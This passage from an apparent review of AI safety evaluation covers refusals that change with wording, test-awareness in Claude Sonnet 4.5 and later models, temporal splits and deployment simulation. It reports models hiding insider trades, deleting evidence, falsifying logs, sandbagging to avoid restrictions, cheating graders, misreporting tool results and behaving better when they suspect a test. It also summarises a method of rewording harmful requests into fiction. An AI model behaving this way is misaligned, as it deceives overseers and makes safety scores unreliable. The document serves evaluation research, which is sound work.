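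These numbers also help to separate the effect of wording from that of exposure. The model handled the blunt versions best of all, even though they were newly written. It answered 60 requests as published and only 12 in blunt form, so it must have refused the blunt version of at least 48 requests that it answered as published. A model that relied on having seen the published prompts would instead refuse the published text and answer the new version.

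*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports the largest increases in failure rate. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells training and test data. They had a language model rewrite the AdvBench requests without alarming words, and the average failure rate of ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0% to 81%, although the paraphrases and translations of Zhou and colleagues had hardly affected the same model.

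The difference probably comes from how much the rewriting changes. Golchin and Wetter also moved each request into a fictional setting, such as a game world, which is a well-known way to get around refusals. They graded for the original intent and for whether the advice would work in reality, so the answers were not harmless stories. Still, the experiment can't show how much of the rise comes from removing the alarming words.

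*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) suggests that the words alone matter much less. Replacing charged words in harmful requests lowered refusal rates by 8 to 20 percentage points across five sizes of Qwen3.5, with the smallest drop in the largest model. The share of replies that a separate automated judge rated harmful rose by less than 3 points. Many refusals were evidently replaced by harmless replies, which a keyword count would have recorded as failures.

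### A published scenario that models handled worse

Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested models on the original and reworded versions of a scenario from November 2023. In the scenario, an AI model can trade on inside information to protect a company's future. In the original research, GPT-4 often made the trade and then concealed the reason for it. In the Aithos experiment, which is the basis for *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* (January 2026), several models did worse on the published wording than on many of the new ones, the opposite of what a transductive shortcut would produce.

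Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, fifty slightly shorter, fifty slightly longer and fifty much longer. It ran every version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

Claude Sonnet 4 never showed the behaviour with any version of the prompt. Llama 3.3 showed it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording and in about 1% with the much shorter variants. For Qwen 3, the rate was about 31% with the published wording, close to zero with the much shorter variants and very low with the much longer ones. Testing Qwen 3 on the published prompt alone would have made it look less safe than it was on most of the variants.

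Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 met the scenario in training and that this made them more likely to misbehave when they saw it again. The evidence for this is thin, because Claude Haiku 3's violations also peaked around the published wording, even though Aithos says that model should not have had access to the scenario. For the peak in older models, Aithos suggests that the published prompt happens to have a combination of length, structure and framing that is very effective at producing the bad behaviour, so most large changes weaken it. This is quite believable, since researchers tend to publish scenarios that work. It would also account for the results from Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, even if neither had seen the scenario in training.

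Length explains part of the pattern. Llama 2's violation rate rose with the length of the prompt, and the published wording didn't stand out from others of similar length. Llama 3.3 also did badly on many of the longer variants, so its problem wasn't limited to wordings close to the published one. A much shorter version may have to leave out some of the pressure on the model, even if it describes the same forbidden act. Length alone doesn't explain Qwen 3's results, because its violation rate fell again for the longest prompts.

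Another possibility is that the models are imitating GPT-4, which made the trade and lied about it in the original research. A model trained on accounts of that research might continue the same prompt in the same way. If so, the exact wording should produce more violations than close variants. Qwen 3's results don't fit this well, since it failed about as often on variants of similar length. Llama 3.3's results fit better, as its average violation rate was lower on the variants than on the original, but the rate varied so much that some variants may have been nearly as bad as the original. Aithos could look for signs of imitation by checking whether the models' excuses resemble GPT-4's.

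A more basic limitation is that there is only one published prompt. A hundred runs measure a model's behaviour on it fairly well, but they don't show how models respond to published prompts in general. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with dozens of scenarios, some published before and some after each model's training ended. The same limitation applies to the result for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to trade in all 201 versions but misbehaved in 22% of runs on the three staged dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used.

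### Small data sets and unreliable judges

Many gaps in this kind of research are small enough for noise to matter. Common safety data sets contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is 42% to 58%. Between two separate sets of 150 prompts with failure rates around 50%, a gap of up to about 11 points could be due to chance. Testing the same requests in two wordings, as Zhou and colleagues did, reduces this uncertainty because differences between requests cancel out.

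Some data sets contain fewer distinct prompts than their size suggests. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. They kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207. A model that has learned to refuse one prompt in a large group will probably refuse the rest, so scoring every prompt counts the same success many times.

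An automated judge can create a false gap between two models' safety scores. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which OpenAI's o1 gave safe replies to about 88% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 79%. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When people graded the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant. The automated judge had underrated the safety of Claude's replies more than that of o1's.

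The same could happen with two sets of prompts. A reply to a blunt request is usually either a short refusal or plain compliance, while a reply to an indirect question may be a general explanation that is harder to classify. If the judge wrongly flags more of these explanations, the new prompts will look more dangerous than they are. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on over five million replies. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so at least one of the judges must have been wrong quite often.

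An unreliable judge can also hide a real difference in failure rates. Suppose a model never fails on 100 published prompts and fails on 10 of 100 new ones. With perfect grading, the difference would be clear. Addepalli and colleagues found that their judge flagged 10.5% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 22.7% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, the measured failure rates would be about 10.5% and 17.2%, and with only 100 prompts in each set, that difference could easily be chance.

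### Dependence on wording and its causes

Refusals almost certainly depend on wording. Addepalli and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Karne all found requests that a model refused in one form and answered in another. In the last two of these studies, checks on intent and grading rule out the most obvious errors. The size of the effect depends mainly on what the rewording changes. A plain paraphrase may have almost no effect on average, while hiding the aim of the request can have a very large effect.

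None of these studies shows that earlier training on the published prompts caused the difference. A model could learn to refuse blunt requests from thousands of other examples, and then do well on AdvBench without ever having seen it. That would still be a problem for anyone relying on the score, because the model would be less reliable at refusing harmful requests that are worded indirectly. Training on more varied wordings might fix this, but removing AdvBench from the training data wouldn't.

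Evidence about the cause is better when the training is public. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the safety data changed which prompts broke a model more than retraining alone did. Almost all of this extra change was on prompts from a collection that had probably also supplied some of the removed training data. Beyer and colleagues give another example, R2D2, a model trained to resist attacks that search for text to make it begin its reply with a set phrase. It holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrase, but is vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the request instead.

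## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and training that resembled the tests

Outsiders can compare training with test results better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, than for any other released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model, covers its test scores, some of its training and its internal activity. It scored much better than earlier Claude models. Remarks that it seemed to be in a test also appeared far more often in its output, and some of its training had closely resembled the tests.

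### Better scores and more talk of tests

One group of tests uses staged dilemmas about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the same three kinds that Kutasov and colleagues used. Anthropic ran about 52,000 of these prompts on each model, half of them with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it answers. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice, both times with extended thinking off. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had consistently crossed ethical lines in such scenarios.

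In a broader test, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools in conversations built from hundreds of scenario ideas, and another model scores the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5's score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Sonnet 4, the previous best. Apollo Research found no strategic deception in an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of runs, depending on the task.

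In about 13% of the auditor's transcripts, however, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the situation looked like a test or a trick. Apollo counted unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. The UK's AI Security Institute found such remarks, unprompted, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests early in post-training, and then became more inclined to think about whether it was being tested.

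The model's reasons for suspecting a test weren't always good. In a scenario about AI agents colluding, it suspected a test correctly, but partly because it was working autonomously and could edit configuration files. Both are fairly common in real use, so a model that treats them as signs of a test will sometimes mistake real work for a test.

### Internal signs of recognition

A model may recognise a test without saying so. To check for this, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which researchers can match to a concept. It compared an early snapshot of the model, taken after it had learned to predict text, with the finished model. On the alignment tests, the features that had strengthened most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of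 AI safety.

In the synthetic honeypot scenarios, the researchers measured features only while the model was reading the prompt, so the increase there can't be a side effect of the model writing that it was in a test. The features hardly changed on random pretraining documents. Features for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had also weakened, which is a sign of real improvement.

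Another method exaggerates whatever differs between two models. At each step of a reply, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score. The researchers changed Sonnet 4.5's scores according to this formula, with Sonnet 4 as the old model:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

With *α* = 1, the amplified model described the honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in the reply. Sonnet 4.5 had discussed one scenario as if it were real, but the amplified model wrote that the same scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have partly recognized the test without saying so.

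### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that seemed related to it. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. One, for example, was the activity for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario minus the activity for a sentence announcing a real one. Anthropic then pushed the model's activity away from one direction at a time while the model responded to the tests.

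| Scenarios | Normal runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, worst result with suppression | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

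On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also produced misaligned actions. Pushing along ten random features reduced these mentions less and never led to a misaligned action. Disturbing the network therefore does not by itself explain the result.

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant at a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students. Before an upcoming compliance scan, a maintenance window allows it to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything and didn't mention a test. With one direction in its activations suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. However, the model didn't discuss the decision to delete at all. That is unusual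 when models misbehave without such interference, so the suppression may also have impaired its reasoning.

The 8–9% rate is the worst of 14 results, so chance probably inflates it. If the true misalignment rate were 4% with each direction suppressed, the highest of 14 independent results on 100 prompts would still average between 7% and 8%. On the other hand, the model may still have recognised some of the tests, which would lower the rate. With only 100 prompts, 9% is statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11%, so Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots may have depended largely on recognising the test.

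On research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its improvement over Sonnet 4 when its recognition of tests was suppressed. It mentioned a test in every normal run, but with recognition suppressed it misbehaved in only a few percent of runs, far below Sonnet 4's rate. On financial crimes, suppression did not change its behaviour.

Anthropic described the honeypots as coming from a distribution "very similar to ones we used in training". Recognition thus seems to have mattered most in the test known to be closest to the training material, as one would expect if training had taught the model to behave well when it noticed this kind of scenario. But three sets of scenarios are too few to establish the pattern, and they also differ in other ways.

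Suppressing recognition raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. The training between that snapshot and the final model must have improved behaviour in a way that didn't depend on recognising tests. In conversations with the automated auditor, suppression mainly made the final model more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios, but the model didn't start to pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic concluded that recognition accounts for some of the improvement but not all of it.

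### Pan and Greenblatt's argument

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, drew a more worrying conclusion from the card in 2025. They argued that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 in environments resembling its alignment tests, and that this had taught the model to recognise such settings. Since recognition seems to make the model behave better, its improved scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

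The resemblance between training and tests is well established. Besides the sentence about the honeypots, Anthropic confirmed in its next major system card that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling scenarios that allow egregious misbehaviour, such as the blackmail suite. There is no evidence that the test prompts themselves were in the training set. The training and test prompts seem to have belonged to the same families, and a check for copied text wouldn't reveal that kind of overlap.

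It is less certain that this training taught the model to recognise tests. Anthropic reviewed a large amount of the model's behaviour in later training and found the same sort of remarks, mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by agents. In one, the model wrote of a decision point "designed to test my alignment". Anthropic did not have a complete explanation, but expected the behaviour to be related to an expansion of its safety training, which now covered misconduct similar to some of the misconduct it tested for. The timing and location of the remarks fit that explanation, but also fit others. A model that had learned elsewhere to spot artificial situations would make such remarks in these environments too, because they look the most artificial.

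The suppression experiments support the idea that recognising a test improves behaviour, at least in some scenarios. Apollo also found that in some cases the snapshot was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness of a test, and could not rule out that this partly explained the low deception rates.

Even if all three premises hold, it matters how much they weaken the scores as evidence. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that its evidence of safety was still sound. Behaviour in training, testing and pilot use was broadly consistent. In many scenarios the model never mentioned tests, and the scenarios where it did would have seemed odd to a human reader too. Anthropic also had a model monitor about 10% of the actions that Sonnet 4.5 snapshots took for Anthropic staff in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The monitoring found no more concerning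 behaviour than with earlier models.

The monitoring is good evidence about ordinary engineering work. But engineers rarely give an AI agent a chance to blackmail someone or erase an incriminating file, so the pilot included few situations like those in the staged tests. Pan and Greenblatt's argument applies most to high-stakes situations that don't look staged, and neither the tests nor the pilot included many of those.

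### Recognition without alignment training

A model can start to talk about alignment tests without training on anything like them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs on alignment tests during capability training. The model was an early stage of o3 that had not yet had any safety training. It was learning to solve problems through reinforcement learning, and none of its training environments dealt with alignment.

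This recognition was quite specific, since its rate stayed at zero on tests of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, increased on both kinds of test. A model might reason about whether hidden tests will check its code or what a grader will reward. It can do this without determining whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it may be wrong about what earns a reward.

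Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one scenario, where the model can falsify a log to hide values above a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model's incentives mattered more. OpenAI used two versions of another test, telling the model in the original that a high score would block its deployment and in the variant that a low score would. Awareness of the evaluation rose significantly over training only in the original, where the model had a reason to underperform.

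Recognizing tests did not make this model behave well. In a scenario where it could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall. In many other alignment tests, the rate stayed high or rose. Learning problem-solving skills seems to have taught the model that graders matter without teaching it that they want honesty.

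The alignment training that followed had uneven effects, as a comparison with the released model shows.

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

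In the log scenario, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about graders.

Further evidence suggests that this happens in models besides o3. OpenAI reports similar increases in more recent training runs, and *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an OpenAI model that already reasoned explicitly about reward when it entered alignment training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says he expects this to be the default for anyone who trains modern models with reinforcement learning.

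### How to separate the two causes

Sonnet 4.5 also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's result weakens the case that training on honeypots caused the model to recognise tests. It doesn't refute that case, because models from two developers can acquire the same behaviour in different ways.

The cleanest experiment would start several copies of Sonnet 4.5 from a snapshot taken before the honeypot training. One copy would get the original training, a second would get the same amount of training with ordinary dilemmas in place of the honeypots, and a third would get no alignment training. If all three came to mention tests about equally often, general reinforcement learning would be enough to explain the remarks. If only the copy trained on honeypots did so, Pan and Greenblatt would be right about the cause. The researchers should also suppress test recognition in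 each copy, because how often a model recognises tests doesn't show how much its good behaviour depends on recognising them.

Test scenarios from several unrelated families would help separate the two explanations. Training on honeypots should have its largest effect on scenarios that share features with them, such as convenient maintenance windows and emails that reveal a secret, while a general habit of thinking about graders should appear more widely. Even without new training, Anthropic could plot how often the remarks occurred over time and check whether they increased before the model saw its first honeypot. Anthropic has published neither analysis for Sonnet 4.5. It found that the model made no such remarks in a sample of its dangerous-capability tests, but this doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's model also made none on capability tests.

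Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, comes closest to this experiment. Anthropic trained it on chat conversations in which a user's problem had a convenient but unethical solution, instead of on the honeypot-like prompts. These conversations are similar to the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues tested. Anthropic also reports in the model's system card that it removed parts of its training that had accidentally encouraged other recent models to reason about tests.

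These changes had less effect on test recognition than one might expect. Opus 4.5 discussed whether it was being tested in fewer than 10% of the automated auditor's investigations. Its awareness score was similar to Sonnet 4.5's, higher than Opus 4.1's and somewhat lower than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, the Claude model most prone to such remarks until then. Anthropic attributes the improvement over Haiku 4.5 to having removed the training. It suspects that the remaining awareness came partly from training Opus 4.5 to think more carefully about the motives behind users' prompts.

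Recognising tests seems to have mattered much less to Opus 4.5's behaviour than to Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing recognition in Sonnet 4.5 removed much of its improvement on the honeypots. Anthropic judged from experiments on Opus 4.5's internal activity that a far less test-aware version would behave only slightly worse than the real model, and still substantially better than Opus 4.1.

Both causes may well have affected Sonnet 4.5. General reinforcement learning could make a model notice artificial situations, and rewards for good behaviour in staged scenarios could then teach it to behave well when it notices one. This would explain why OpenAI's model recognised tests and misbehaved anyway, and why Opus 4.5 still recognised tests but its good behaviour depended less on recognising them. But Opus 4.5 is a different model, and Anthropic changed several parts of the training at once, so comparing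 it with Sonnet 4.5 can't show which change made the difference.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute used its own scenarios to test Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had each model work as a research assistant inside an AI company, where it was asked to monitor or change the behaviour of another model, or sometimes of a model with its own name. A model could resist the change by quietly doing the work badly.

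None of the four models sabotaged the research. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but reviewers found only false alarms in the sample they checked. This is outside evidence that good behaviour carried over to scenarios Anthropic didn't write, but it is little help in judging how much Sonnet 4.5 had improved. Opus 4.1 didn't sabotage the research either, although it generally mentioned tests less, so the scenarios didn't reproduce the difference between the two models that Anthropic's own tests had shown.

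Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 also frequently refused the work. They objected, for example, to research that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing, and sometimes to taking part in their own training. Open refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves less evidence about what the model would do after accepting the task.

The institute worked hard to make the tests realistic. Souly and colleagues built on Petri, the public version of Anthropic's automated auditor, and imitated the tools and messages of Claude Code. To check how realistic the simulation was, they summarised tasks that institute staff had done with Claude Code and ran them again in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

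The models could recognise the simulation when it contained a chance for sabotage. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short account of the same work, distinguishes recognition based on the environment, such as unconvincing tool outputs, from recognition based on the task. Better simulation had mostly removed the clues in the environment. The task is harder to disguise because developers rarely give models such sensitive work in real use, so a sensible model might suspect a test however realistic the details were.

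| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These rates from Souly and colleagues include passing remarks, and the models often then treated the situation as real. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but the two had similar scores on Anthropic's auditor. The effect of Anthropic's training changes on how often a model says it is being tested therefore depends on the scenarios used to measure it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning, where such remarks would be most likely.

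Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught. Their scenarios couldn't rule this out because the model suspected a test in a quarter of cases and could identify the tests when asked.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

Later models still recognised tests, and this recognition became harder to measure. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a mid-2026 overview, reports that analysis of internal activity showed Claude Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning. Even stated recognition can be hard to compare between models. *Claude Opus 4.8 the System Card* reports that Anthropic found more of it in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, while results from Petri, which Anthropic thought were wrong, suggested the opposite.

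Newer models do not always behave well when they recognise a test. The overview also describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark, whose outputs identified scenarios as tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Its outputs called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but the model still acted covertly and deliberately underperformed to protect its deployment.

Anthropic reported a measure based on internal activity for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator model with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge rated the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that recognition of a test was connected to a specific choice or action. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

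The 43% isn't comparable to Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted what the model said openly. It also isn't a failure rate, because recognition could affect good choices as well as bad ones. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had at least published rates of misaligned actions with recognition suppressed.

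Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when it was given a line stating that the honeypot measured agent behaviour. This is a small piece of evidence about the direction of the effect, but it is very tentative and comes from a single environment. peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, and later withdrew the post's original title, which described the model as paranoid.

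Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark that peralice was helping to build. Its cheating rate averaged about 10% over the whole benchmark, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. To check this result, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a scoring flaw that nobody had planted as bait. The model cheated when peralice raised the target score so that honest work wouldn't easily reach it. From what peralice saw, Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, which would mean that its much better benchmark score overstates the improvement.

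## Data split by date and comparisons with later real use

Outsiders often know roughly when a model's training ended. Inputs that first appear after that date can't have been used in training, so they are the closest an outsider can get to unseen inputs. A developer can go further and compare the behaviour it expected from its tests with the model's behaviour after release.

### How a temporal split works

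A temporal split has five steps:

1. Give every item the date on which it first appeared, not the date on which someone collected it.
2. Fix a cut-off date.
3. Use only earlier items for training, for choosing among models and for setting thresholds. The labels on those items must also date from before the cut-off.
4. Freeze the system.
5. Score it on the later items month by month, because a single average can hide a steady decline.

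A random split usually gives a better score than a split of the same data by date. One reason, as with XSTest, is that near-copies end up in both the training and test sets. If a jailbreak appears in March and users post 50 variants of it within a few weeks, a system tested on a random fifth of the data has trained on about 40 of them. In real use, the first variants would have arrived before the system had trained on any.

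A random split also allows a detector to train on prompts written after the ones it is tested on. For example, a detector trained on a random sample of the whole year can be tested on a prompt from March after training on attacks from December. Later attacks often refine earlier ones, so the December data helps the detector classify the March prompt, but that data did not exist in March.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of split can matter. A new family of attacks appears every month for ten months, and each lasts only that month. A detector catches 95% of attacks from families it has trained on and 40% of the rest. With a random split it scores 95%, because every family is in the training set. If it is trained on the first eight months and tested on the last two, it scores 40%. If half of the attacks in the last two months instead came from old families, it would score 67.5%.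 The score on a temporal split therefore depends on the share of test attacks that come from families in the training data, which is the coverage *c* in the formula for deployment failure.

### Malware detectors that aged badly

Malware researchers ran into this problem before language models were widely used. Published detectors of malicious Android apps had scored up to 0.99 on F1, the measure that R-Judge also uses, and *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) examined whether those scores meant that detection was a solved problem.

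One study rebuilt malware detectors from earlier papers and tested them on about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly 10% of them malicious. With random splits, the DREBIN detector scored about 0.9. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, its average score fell below 0.6. A second detector, MaMaDroid, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

Pendlebury and colleagues also require that the malicious and harmless items come from the same period and that the test set contain a realistic share of malicious items. If the two periods differ, a detector can learn to recognise an app's age, for example from the programming interfaces it uses, and appear to recognise malice. A safety filter could go wrong in the same way if its harmful prompts came from a list published in 2023 and its harmless ones from recent chat logs. If the share of malicious items is too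 large, false alarms look rarer than they are and F1 rises.

The drop doesn't show how much of the earlier score came from near-copies and how much the apps had changed. Malware authors also alter their programs to escape detection, which most chatbot users have no reason to do. So malware is a better precedent for jailbreaks than for ordinary requests.

### Dated problems for language models

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces with their publication dates, so testers can score each model only on problems published after its training data ended. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data may have included the earlier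 problems.

Comparing several models with different cut-off dates makes it safer to infer that exposure caused the difference in scores. If exposure is the cause, each model's score should fall around its own cut-off, whereas harder contests in September would have lowered every model's score that month. The studies of released models on familiar safety prompts did not include this comparison.

Safety prompts are harder to split by date. Contest sites publish new problems every week, while the best-known lists of harmful requests were each released all at once, so every prompt in a list has the same date. The training cut-off is also less clear, because the date companies publish usually refers to pretraining text, while most safety training comes later and may include prompts written months after that date.

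### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses timestamped conversations with real users over ten months, including both harmless requests and jailbreak attempts. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks, pieces of text that work with almost any harmful request.

A detector trained once missed 4% of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week missed 0.3%. Both were set to raise false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs.

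The weekly updates used no new human labels. The detector labelled the new inputs itself and trained on those labels, which works only if most new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the old detector to recognise them. Piet and colleagues concluded that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for this to work. The unchanged detector still caught 96% of attacks, which supports their conclusion. People who copy jailbreaks from forums keep old attacks in circulation, so coverage is high for this kind of input.

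Self-training is weakest on attacks unlike earlier ones, because the detector will label them harmless and then train on those wrong labels. For these attacks, the researchers tried a second method that doesn't depend on what an input looks like. It combines the input with requests known to be harmful and checks whether a model then answers them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall but caught some unfamiliar ones that the updated detector did not.

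These detectors are separate from the model, like the filters in *Rapid Response*. The experiment measures how quickly knowledge of attacks goes out of date, but not how quickly a model's own refusals do.

### Continuing old conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a product in use can base its tests on what users sent the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

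1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and record how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

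A grader model checked each reply for 20 kinds of failure, including sexual content, help with violent crime and invented tool results. The simulation covers one reply at a time. In early trials, simulating several turns made no meaningful difference.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, after the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying information and included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was the main test.

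The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
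| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and auditing the simulated replies would have revealed it before release.

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding on a release. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

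### How good the forecasts were

Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecast and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some failures are always far more common than others, so a forecast can correlate strongly with the real rates without predicting how they change. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

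That guess was one of two baselines that Williams and colleagues tried to beat. The other used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers related each earlier model's score on these prompts to its failure rate in use, then forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate from that relationship. This baseline was bound to be rough because it was fitted to only three earlier models.

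The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made the simulation's results look worse against them. For each stage, the table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the baseline.

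| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption of no change. It probably did better than the Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't count the corrected result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not convincingly beat either baseline.

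The simulation was more useful for failures whose rate changed substantially. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by at least half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for eight of these the simulation came closer to the actual new rate than the assumption of no change did. Across all three new releases, there were 13 changes of that size in the categories that the Challenging Prompts cover. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts for seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 and the Challenging Prompts for 16.

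### Test scores that parted from use

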